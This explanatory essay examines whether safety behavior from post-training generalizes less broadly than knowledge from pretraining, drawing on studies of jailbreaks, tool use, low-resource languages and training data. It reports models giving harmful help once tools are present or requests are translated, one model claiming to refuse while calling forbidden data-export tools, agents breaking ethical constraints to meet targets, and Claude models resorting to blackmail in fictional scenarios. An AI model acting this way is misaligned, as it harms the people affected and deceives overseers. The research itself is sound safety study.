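# Why post-trained behavior might generalize less broadly than pretrained knowledge

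## What pretraining and post-training do, and what the claim says

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Most of what the model can say about the world comes from this stage, including what people value and what harms them. Post-training covers all the later training that shapes how the model responds, turning it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. It uses far less data, but it supplies most of the model's tendency to act in line with what it learned about values and harms. A long-running claim in AI safety research is that this tendency generalizes less broadly than the knowledge from pretraining.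 On this view, a model may behave well in situations like those in its training and badly in others, even where it could still correctly answer a question about how to behave.

### From text predictor to assistant

Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage of training for an open model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend them to long documents. For the larger version, all this took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

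To see what each stage does, suppose someone with no role in a drug trial types, "Give me the names and diagnoses of the patients in this trial."

During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that really came next more probable. Formally, it minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

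where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula marks a text as good or bad conduct. Still, predicting court reports, nursing manuals and forum quarrels well requires picking up a great deal about what people object to. The result is a base model, and a base model continues documents. After the patient request it might produce a second request, a clerk's reply from a novel or a paragraph on privacy law, whichever looks likely as the next stretch of text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has an example of such drift in its guide for labelling model outputs: a request for guidance on physically hurting people, followed by a passage on how a coach differs from a teacher.

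Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies to example requests. For a request $x$ and reply $y$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is nearly the one above but counts only the assistant's tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists training settings with exactly this form for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In an example reply to the patient request, the assistant might decline, explain that the records are confidential and point to the study coordinator. After training on enough such pairs, the model answers requests instead of extending them.

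Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimization, the method used in both Olmo generations, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For example, the worse reply might lecture the user while refusing, or refuse and then reveal a patient's name.

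In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For OLMo 2, a verifier scored replies to mathematics problems and to instructions with checkable constraints, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. No such check exists for the patient request, so people or another model must grade the replies.

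The line between pretraining and post-training is blurry. Olmo 3's last phases before post-training already include instruction data and written-out reasoning, so even its "base" model has been trained on text that resembles an assistant's work. Post-training rewards good replies to the requests in its own dataset, but none of its objectives specifies what the model should do with a request unlike any of those.

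### Value knowledge and value-driven behavior

Value knowledge is what a model can correctly say or judge about what people value and what is harmful. Value-driven behavior is what a model does when a situation calls for acting on those values. To test a model's value knowledge, we could ask it whether giving patients' records to a stranger would wrong the patients. To test its value-driven behavior, we could give it access to the records and have a stranger ask for them. Neither definition assumes that a model understands or cares about anything.

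Researchers have several names for the gap between the two. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) calls it a value–action gap and finds that it persists when models reason explicitly before they respond. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) calls it a knowledge–action gap and finds it in people too. Both humans and models gave answers on a standard values questionnaire that matched their choices in concrete scenarios only modestly. A gap alone is therefore weak evidence of anything peculiar to how models learn.

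It can be very large, though. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven areas of wrongdoing and gave five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) two versions of each, one asking them to identify the harm and one asking for help in committing it. He counted how often a model clearly recognized the harm and then gave substantive help. The rate was 4 percent for human trafficking and 79 percent for surveillance design. Commercial models complied far less, with average rates ranging from 0.2 percent of the requests for help (Claude Opus 4.7) to 12.6 percent (GPT-4.1), although Bugaud reached them through a product that may add its own filters.

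Bugaud's requests were all ordinary chat messages. If a model designs a surveillance system in chat, its developers may never have trained it to decline such work, or never meant to. The claim about generalization requires a distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later. A knowledge–action gap is evidence for the claim when the model shows the trained behavior in the familiar setting but not in the unfamiliar one, while still having the knowledge in both.

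### The same request in an unfamiliar form

Give the assistant a database and the patient request changes character. Models now often work as agents, which means that they can call tools: functions that query records, send messages or move money. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models with mock tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. In one pharmaceutical case, under an adversarially worded request, a model replied "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols" and nonetheless called the functions that query clinical data and export a document, with forbidden parameters. The written reply labels the request correctly, and the tool calls carry it out. (The benchmark scores the last message, after all tool calls have ended, so some of its cases may be models that fetched the records and then declined to pass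 them on. For the patients that is better, but the forbidden query still happened.)

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo et al., 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. Eight open-weight models received the same harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, in several settings, from plain conversation to a setting with tools and an instruction to use them. Refusals fell in all eight models, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 percent of the requests in conversation and about 10 percent with tools. Gemma-4-12B had the smallest drop, from 93.5 to 78 percent. Telling a model that it was an agent, without giving it tools, made little difference. Listing the tools while still asking for an answer in words lowered refusals in every model.

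Rodríguez and colleagues could also separate harmful from harmless requests in both settings using the models' internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes before its output), so the information was still there. With tools present, the models refused only at a stronger harm signal.

This is about the most direct evidence currently available for the claim, but it has weaknesses. A judge model scored the conversations while a parser looked for forbidden tool calls, so the direction of the drop is more reliable than its exact size. Researchers can read harmfulness from a model's activations, but that does not establish that the model uses this information. The comparison also does not show what safety data the eight models were trained on, so the unfamiliarity of tools is only a reasonable guess at the cause of the drop. Whether the knowledge holds up better than the behavior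 is itself disputed. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) found that internal harm signals also degrade when the wording of requests shifts.

### Mismatched generalization

The claim goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which gives two explanations for why users could still talk safety-trained models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 into producing forbidden content. One is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model has many capabilities that safety training didn't cover. When an input relies on one of these capabilities, the model can understand it and respond competently, but without the caution it learned in safety training.

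Wei and colleagues concluded that because a bigger model trained on more text has more capabilities, safety training will leave more of them uncovered unless it broadens too. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they restrain. Their evidence for the hypothesis was indirect. They showed that inputs designed around their two principles got past refusals more reliably than improvised ones, but they did not examine the companies' training data, and they wrote of what safety training "likely" left out.

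Their other answer, "competing objectives", is a rival explanation. Training aims to make a model helpful, safe and able to follow instructions, and these goals sometimes conflict. A model may then misbehave in a situation that safety training covered well, because it followed another objective instead. Many results fit either explanation. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents tasks with a performance target that honest work might not reach. Eleven of the twelve models broke ethical or legal constraints in some runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. When the researchers later asked the eleven to grade their own violations, they judged 61 to 96 percent of them unethical, depending on the model. Breaking constraints that they can recognize looks like a failure to generalize,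 but the models could just as well have put the target ahead of a constraint that they applied correctly elsewhere.

In 2023 the claim concerned users who extract forbidden content, but by 2026 it also covered what models do on their own initiative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional workplace scenarios. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, or whether it was a side effect of training for other skills, and concluded that a gap in the safety training data was largely responsible. The great majority of the relevant data was chat without tools, and in situations it didn't cover, the model seemed to fall back on its pretraining prior, the behavior it learned before post-training. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they worked at Anthropic and knew what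 the training data contained.

### Breadth, depth and persistence

People who call safety training "narrow" can mean that it lacks breadth, depth or persistence. The claim here is about breadth, which is how many kinds of new situations a trained behavior carries over to. Depth is how far into a response the behavior still affects the output. For example, a model may open with a refusal but have little tendency to refuse once a reply is under way. Persistence is how well the behavior survives further training.

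A model can have any combination of these properties. One model could refuse in every setting, but only because of how its replies begin. Another could keep refusing throughout a long reply, but only in chat. A third could refuse in every setting and throughout its replies, yet stop after brief fine-tuning on bad examples.

Researchers nonetheless move freely between breadth and depth. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured breadth. Of the harmful requests that five models refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call in a matched version with tools. The matched prompts also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. To interpret this result, the paper cites Qi and colleagues (2024), whose evidence that safety training reaches only a few tokens into a response concerns depth. The two might be connected, because a tool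 call starts with different tokens from an English sentence, and a habit confined to a sentence's opening words might not carry over. The experiment did not test this hypothesis.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful data cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal representation of harmfulness. Together, these results suggest that value knowledge outlasts value-driven behavior under further training, but they are not evidence about how either fares in a new situation.

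*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how models retain safety behavior, describes refusal as a special case rather than a broadly supported capability. Its evidence is that replies to harmful requests resemble one another more than replies to ordinary requests do, and that training on a fixed refusal works much like training on any other fixed sentence. This doesn't show that refusal generalizes narrowly, because a model can decline many kinds of request with the same sentence. The sections below treat breadth, depth and persistence separately.

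### Five proposed explanations

Researchers have offered five main reasons why post-trained behavior might be narrow. The first is that post-training uses too little data, or data with too little coverage (too few types of situation). The second, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that knowledge and ability come from pretraining, while post-training mostly selects a style or format for expressing them. The third, the shallow alignment account, is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. The fourth is that post-training changes the weights only slightly, either by changing few parameters (a sparse update) or by moving them in few directions (a low-rank update). The fifth is that models learn shortcuts, which are rules that fit the training data by relying on an incidental feature of the prompts and fail when that feature is absent.

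## Whether knowledge and behavior are tested by the same standard

All five explanations assume that trained behavior carries over less well than knowledge, but some of the apparent gap could come from how researchers measure the two. They usually score knowledge by average accuracy on ordinary questions. If a model answers 90 percent of a medical exam correctly, people say it knows medicine despite the questions it got wrong. People often judge safety behavior by whether anyone can find a single prompt that makes the model misbehave. By that standard, a model that reveals one patient's diagnosis fails, even if it refused many such requests first.

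### One failure in a hundred trials

Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly 99 percent of the time and also declines a harmful request 99 percent of the time. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ trials is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a model fails 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent in 100 independent trials and over 99 percent in 500. This holds for both the factual question and the harmful request. But on a benchmark, the factual result would count as 99 percent accuracy, while a team looking for safety failures would most likely report that it had gotten the model to comply with the harmful request.

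Real failures aren't independent. A model might fail on the same request every time and never on the other 99, so repeating those 99 would reveal no failures. An attacker learns from each refusal and rewords the request, and may therefore need far fewer attempts than the formula gives. The calculation shows only that two equally reliable abilities can receive opposite verdicts, not how often safety training fails.

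It makes sense to hold a deployed model to a worst-case standard because one failure may be enough to do the harm. A hospital can't undo a leak by pointing to 99 refusals, and someone who wants the records can keep asking. This is an equally good reason to hold the model's knowledge of drug doses to that standard. A worst-case result is enough to conclude that a model isn't safe enough to guard patient records, but we can't conclude that its behavior generalizes less broadly than its knowledge unless we give both the same test.

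### Knowledge under harder tests

Knowledge also often fails when researchers test it in unfamiliar ways. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The first set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings, with the description always before the name. The largest GPT-3 model then produced the right name from a description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from a name only 0.1 percent of the time. On a second set of facts, with the name first, it scored 50 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse. The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

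These facts came from a small amount of later training, so the experiment may tell us as much about fine-tuning as about pretraining. For knowledge from pretraining, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and then asked it to name the child of each parent. The headline figures are 79 percent for parents and 33 percent for children, but they have different denominators. The second question covered only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, so on those pairs accuracy fell from 100 percent to 33. Even this was with generous scoring, because one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. If the researchers had scored it the way people often score safety, requiring all ten to be correct, the result could only have been lower. (GPT-4's privacy training may have made it reluctant to answer, but Llama-1 base models,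 which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.)

Later work traced much of the effect to how models train. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with zero for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. Research on the problem continued in 2026 with *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

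Rewording lowers performance less, at least for stronger models. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for tasks such as coding, database queries and elementary math, and split each into short pieces. When 15 models received all the pieces of an instruction at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance on average. Three of the smaller models kept between 86 and 92 percent.

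Performance was much worse when a simulated user revealed the same pieces over a conversation, at most one per turn. It fell by an average of 39 percent, and every model got worse. In a follow-up with two of the models, even two-turn conversations caused losses. Repeating everything in a final message recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction, 59.1 in conversation and 76.6 with the final repetition.

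Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times per condition. They called the 90th-percentile score "aptitude" and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". In conversation, aptitude fell by 16 percent while unreliability more than doubled, leaving about 50 points between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction. So whether these models still have the skill in a long conversation depends heavily on which runs we count. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the capability is still there but the interaction between user and model breaks down. They also report a method that recovers much of the loss.

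These experiments make it hard to argue that knowledge in general is robust while behavior is fragile. But none of them tested knowledge of values, which could still degrade less than arithmetic does in a long conversation.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction that cognitive scientists have used for decades to deal with a similar problem. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about gravity, but their poor motor control hides this when they drop their toys. In other cases, the failure remains after the obstacle is removed. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language so that its vocal tract would no longer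 limit it, and it still didn't learn the grammar.

Firestone was writing about comparisons between people and image-recognition systems, but the distinction between competence and performance also applies to two abilities of one model. Researchers tend to credit a model with knowledge if some reasonable question draws it out, which is a test of competence. Value-driven behavior is performance by definition, because it is whatever the model actually does. If we compare the two directly, we should expect a gap even in a model that learned both equally well. That gap doesn't excuse the behavior, just as knowing the confidentiality rules doesn't excuse a nurse who hands over the records anyway. But to compare how far knowledge and behavior generalize, we have to measure performance for both.

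### A matched test

A fair test would start from one set of items and turn each item into both a question and a request, as with the patient records earlier. Both versions would then go through the same shift, such as translation into Swahili. The researchers would give the model the same number of attempts at each and apply the same rule, either the average or the worst case. What matters is then the drop in each measure from the familiar setting to the new one:

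$$\Delta_K = K_{\text{familiar}} - K_{\text{new}} \qquad \Delta_B = B_{\text{familiar}} - B_{\text{new}}$$

If the claim is right, the behavior score $B$ should drop more than the knowledge score $K$, so $\Delta_B > \Delta_K$. Suppose correct judgments fell from 96 to 84 percent and correct refusals from 95 to 50 percent. The drops would be 12 and 45 points, consistent with the claim. But if correct judgments fell to 52 percent, refusals would have dropped mostly because the model misunderstood the requests.

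A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions still gets about half of them right, whereas its refusal rate can fall to zero. The knowledge score therefore has less room to drop, which could skew the comparison. It would help to pair each harmful item with a similar harmless one and score both measures by how well the model tells the two apart. The test also needs to check that the model understands the requests, since a model that doesn't understand a harmful request may give a useless answer that looks safe.

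Rodríguez and colleagues compared chat with tool use, testing knowledge and behavior on the same items and under the same shift. But they measured knowledge from the models' internal activations and behavior by counting refusals, so they scored the two differently.

### The same requests in low-resource languages

Translation comes closest to a matched test because it changes the language and keeps the content. Low-resource languages have little text online, so pretraining covers them thinly, and developers do most of their safety training in English. Both knowledge and behavior should therefore get worse in these languages, and the test compares how much each declines.

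Early results showed only that behavior failed to generalize across languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes work by Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), who translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages. Translation raised the rate at which the prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent. We can't tell from this figure whether the model still recognized the harm.

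*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9 percent of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in a middle group and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. The drop from high-resource to low-resource languages was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, from 85.6 to 28.8 percent, and smallest for Gemma-2-9B, from 94.5 to 70.3 percent. The models still answered most of the harmless requests, so they hadn't simply stopped following instructions.

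For knowledge, they computed a harm score $s(x)$ for each request $x$ from the model's activations, using a direction they had found in high-resource languages. They then measured how well it separated the two kinds of request:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model rarely refused. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it.

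AUC depends only on the order of the scores, though, so it stays the same if every score in a language drops by the same amount. A model that refuses only when the score passes a fixed threshold will then refuse less often. This is roughly what happened in low-resource languages, where harm scores shifted downward. When the researchers used a threshold from high-resource languages to classify low-resource requests, it was often badly placed for Qwen and Llama, although one or two examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve it. So the internal signal, like refusal, did worse in low-resource languages when it was tested with a fixed threshold.

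Balani and Panda (2026) raise a different objection in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*: the knowledge test was too easy. A request for bomb-making instructions differs from a request for a cake recipe in many ways unrelated to harm. They trained a classifier on a model's English activations and applied it to nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless requests and then with harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, scores on the easy version were at least 0.977 in every language. On the hard version, English scored 0.997 and French 0.993, but Telugu scored 0.791, Swahili 0.786 and Amharic 0.561, which is close to guessing. A second model showed the same pattern.

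Aziz and colleagues had also tested Qwen2.5-7B, so a rough comparison is possible. If we rescale Balani and Panda's figures so that guessing is 0 and perfect separation is 1, the three low-resource languages average about 0.43 against 0.99 for English, a loss of a little over half. Refusals by the same model fell by about two-thirds. The prompts and some of the languages differ, and the scales aren't really equivalent, so this is only a hint. It does suggest that the gap shrinks a lot when the knowledge test gets harder. (Balani and Panda used only 450 machine-translated prompts. Their link between a language's resources and the drop also stopped being statistically significant once they accounted for how finely the model's tokenizer splits its words.)

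A third study, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), checked comprehension directly. It gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with it. Each model decided whether to fetch the page, then wrote an answer. On average, models fetched the page for 46.9 percent of the requests in English and 67.4 percent in six other languages.

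Four commercial models from 2025 also received harmless requests to summarize a page. They fetched the page about 95 percent of the time in both English and Igbo, but their fetching for harmful requests rose from 39.1 percent in English to 73.3 percent in Igbo. The change of language and the scoring were the same for both kinds of request, and the models kept their ability to fetch pages while losing much of their caution. This supports the claim that post-trained behavior generalizes less broadly than pretrained knowledge. However, fetching a page takes little understanding, since a web address looks the same in any language, and it doesn't test what the models know about values.

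The written answers show that poor comprehension can also hide a gap. Nawal and colleagues examined the requests for which each model had fetched the page in English. The commercial models gave harmful answers to 45.2 percent of these in English and to between 66.0 and 83.9 percent in the other languages. For four small open-weight models the rate fell instead, from 68.9 percent to between 52.5 and 67.4, mainly because they didn't understand some of the requests. Counting only harmful answers would therefore make the small models look safer in those languages. The researchers audited harmless answers that these models had given in Chinese or Hindi and found that 40.0 percent were genuine refusals, while 51.5 percent were either excuses about language or unusable text.

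The drop in safety isn't universal either. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations, most of them the same few models under different sampling settings. They object to single failure rates because these mix several causes together, and they model the chance of a safe response as

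$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket contains model $j$'s general safety, $\theta_j$, and an adjustment for how it does in language $L$. The second contains the difficulty of prompt $i$, the difficulty of the language, and whatever extra trouble that prompt causes in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

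Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. Sixteen of these were versions of Grok, which gave unsafe responses 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. An audit attributed only 2.2 percent of Grok's responses to incomprehension, so confusion doesn't explain the difference. The method is limited because Zhang and colleagues estimated each language's difficulty from the safety results themselves, not from an independent measure of what the models understood.

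Some trained behavior transfers very well across languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on English preference data alone to continue texts without toxic language. In one small multilingual model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent across 17 languages. They could predict how well the training would transfer to a language from how well the model matched sentences with their translations. In this case, the behavior seems to have spread about as far as the model's knowledge of the languages did. Avoiding insults is probably easier than deciding which requests to decline, and they contrast their result with earlier findings of limited transfer in other safety tasks.

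### Stated values and chosen actions

Another group of studies compares models' stated values with their later choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models how far they agreed with various values in scenarios that varied by country and topic, and then had them pick an action. In a scenario about health in Nigeria, one model rejected "social power" as a value and then chose the action that expressed it. *Knowing But Not Doing* found a modest correlation between stated values and choices, 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Rakshit and colleagues compared stated values with the dialogue that models wrote in 4,941 scenarios. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more reliably than intervening in the reasoning that led to the dialogue.

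These studies cover the same topics when measuring stated values and actions, but they aren't a matched test of knowledge and behavior. Naming one's own priorities differs from correctly judging what would wrong someone, so stated values are at best a stand-in for value knowledge. The studies also lack a familiar setting to serve as a baseline for measuring a drop. Noisy measurement can also produce low correlations. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, perfect agreement between values and actions would produce a correlation of only 0.5. The studies do show that asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict its choices.

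### Which generalizes further

An older dispute concerns the same question in more general terms. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment. *A central AI alignment problem* argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. Soares saw nothing comparable that would push a system's goals toward the ones its developers wanted. His main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans became able to reason about that goal but didn't adopt it, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

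*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds an argument about error correction. Suppose training leaves a model with the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2. Eventually a calculation that relies on the rule will go wrong, giving the model a reason to find the mistake. If training instead left the model with a wish to make people depend on it, no fact would contradict that wish, so the model would correct it only if its other values happened to oppose it.

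Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. The models that score replies during reinforcement learning are often a small addition to a language model, which suggests that the language model already contains most of what judging requires. People write about their values constantly, so a model learns them from ordinary text. An uncertain judge can also assume that an unfamiliar outcome is bad, whereas someone trying to achieve a goal has to explore. He also observes that children know what they want long before they can get it.

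Millidge and Soares disagree less than their slogans suggest, because they mean different things by "alignment". Millidge mostly means the ability to judge outcomes, which is close to knowledge of values, while Soares means what a system pursues. Soares expected language models to become good at moral questions and wrote in advance that he wouldn't count this as evidence against his view. Millidge says that he doesn't fully understand how training instills values in a system that acts. Accepting both arguments leads to a position much like the claim in question, that knowledge of values carries over widely but acting on it does not.

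Both views face some contrary evidence. The near-guessing result in Amharic counts against the idea that judgment generalizes easily. So does a finding cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that models acting as evaluators in 28 languages had trouble with context-dependent harms, such as microaggressions. The transfer of preference training across 17 languages counts against the expectation that trained behavior stays within the settings it was trained in. But Soares's prediction is about future systems that can master whole sciences beyond their training, and refusal rates in Swahili are weak evidence about those systems either way.

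*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, attributes part of the disagreement to each side assuming different amounts of autonomy and supervision. If people or other models check an AI system's actions, its good judgment is useful even when the system wouldn't act on it, because the checker can apply it. A system working on its own has no checker to do this. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

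## How much post-training data there is, and what it covers

The simplest of the five explanations is that developers post-train on too little data. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens and post-training only billions, so a model may not get enough practice acting on what it knows about values for that behavior to generalize as broadly as the knowledge. But the size of this imbalance depends heavily on what we count, and a small dataset can still cover many kinds of situations.

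### Counts for two open models

Two recent model families, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, come with unusually full accounts of their training data. Olmo 3 has a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives the recipe for the small model of the same name.

| Stage | Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion parameters | SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 11.2 trillion tokens |
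| Further training before SFT | 100 billion tokens, mainly math, code and question answering; 50 billion for long documents | 100 billion tokens for long documents; 35 billion of written-out reasoning, used four times |
| SFT | 2.27 million examples, used twice | 1.8 billion tokens, used four times |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | an existing dataset plus new synthetic pairs (no count given) |
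| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | none |

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives post-training totals of 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3. Pretraining was therefore about 130 times as large for Olmo 3 and about 300 times for SmolLM3. But the SmolLM3 total appears to include the 35 billion tokens of written-out reasoning, which Hugging Face assigns to a stage between pretraining and post-training. If we count only the SFT data, SmolLM3's pretraining was about 6,200 times as large.

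Only a small part of this data concerns safety. In the SFT set for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, Ettinger and colleagues list 89,642 safety examples out of 2,268,468, or just under 4 percent. Math and science make up about 42 percent and coding about 30 percent. Safety examples make up about 6 percent of the preference pairs, and the reinforcement learning prompts have no safety category. Measured in tokens rather than examples, safety's share of the SFT data is probably lower, since worked solutions to math problems tend to be long. Hugging Face doesn't list safety among the areas its SFT data was meant to cover.

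The Olmo 3 safety prompts were also reused, from three datasets that the Allen Institute had used for Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe. Ettinger and colleagues had another model write new replies to the prompts.

We can't tell from counts like these which situations the data covers. The "Instruct" version of Olmo 3, which answers without written-out reasoning, was trained on 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the recipe. Of the SFT examples, 227,579 teach the model to use tools. For the patient records, we would want to know how many of those tool-use examples involve a request the model should decline. We can't work that out from the published categories, because they list tool use and safety separately.

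### Tokens and compute

Post-training looks bigger if we measure it in computation. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 GPU-days. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension alone used about 4,700 GPU-days, or 12 percent as much as pretraining.

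Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, mainly because the model has to write replies. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the GPUs can process many tokens in parallel, and every token provides a correction. Replies have to be generated one token at a time, and those of the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generating them used about five times as much GPU capacity as updating the weights. Each reply yields only one score, and if all the replies to a prompt get the same score, the procedure discards them because their scores don't show which way to adjust the model.

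As a result, compute can grow a lot while the data stays the same. The 21-day extension made more passes over the existing prompts, taking the run from 750 training steps to 2,300. Scores were still improving when Ettinger and colleagues ran out of compute, so a developer with more would have had reason to continue. Extending such runs raises post-training's share of compute but may not add any new kinds of situations to the data.

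Surprisingly, the extension also improved Olmo 3 Think's safety scores. Its average on safety benchmarks was 65.3 after SFT and preference training, the two stages with labeled safety data, then 68.8 after the first reinforcement learning run and 83.6 after the extension. This suggests that a model's measured safety can improve a great deal without a larger safety dataset. However, about 7 percent of the reinforcement learning prompts came from the general Tülu 3 collection, so they may have included some safety requests. The improvement is also evidence of broad generalization only if the benchmark requests differ in kind from the training requests.

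### Volume and coverage

Suppose a developer wants a model to protect confidential information and can choose between two datasets. The first has a million rewordings of one chat request for patients' names and diagnoses. The second has a thousand examples spread over a hundred types of situation, such as a database query, a forwarded email, or a long conversation in which the user slowly builds up to the request.

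Let $c$ be the share of situations in deployment that belong to a type in the training data. Let $p$ be the rate of good behavior in those situations and $q$ the rate in all others. Overall, the model behaves well at a rate of

$$G = cp + (1-c)q$$

Suppose the hundred types are equally common in deployment. With the first dataset, $c$ is 0.01, and after a million examples $p$ might be 0.999. With the second, $c$ is 1, but ten examples per type might only raise $p$ to 0.9. If the model behaves well in 30 percent of unfamiliar situations, its overall rate of good behavior is 31 percent with the first dataset and 90 percent with the second. A billion more rewordings of the first request could raise $p$ to 1 at most, which would improve the overall rate by a thousandth of a percentage point.

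But if $q$ is 0.95, the first dataset gives 95 percent and beats the second. The disagreement about breadth is therefore about $q$, which we can't find by counting examples. We can't even count the types without knowing something about how the model generalizes. We might count emailed and chat requests for diagnoses as two types when the model generalizes from one to the other, or as one type when it doesn't.

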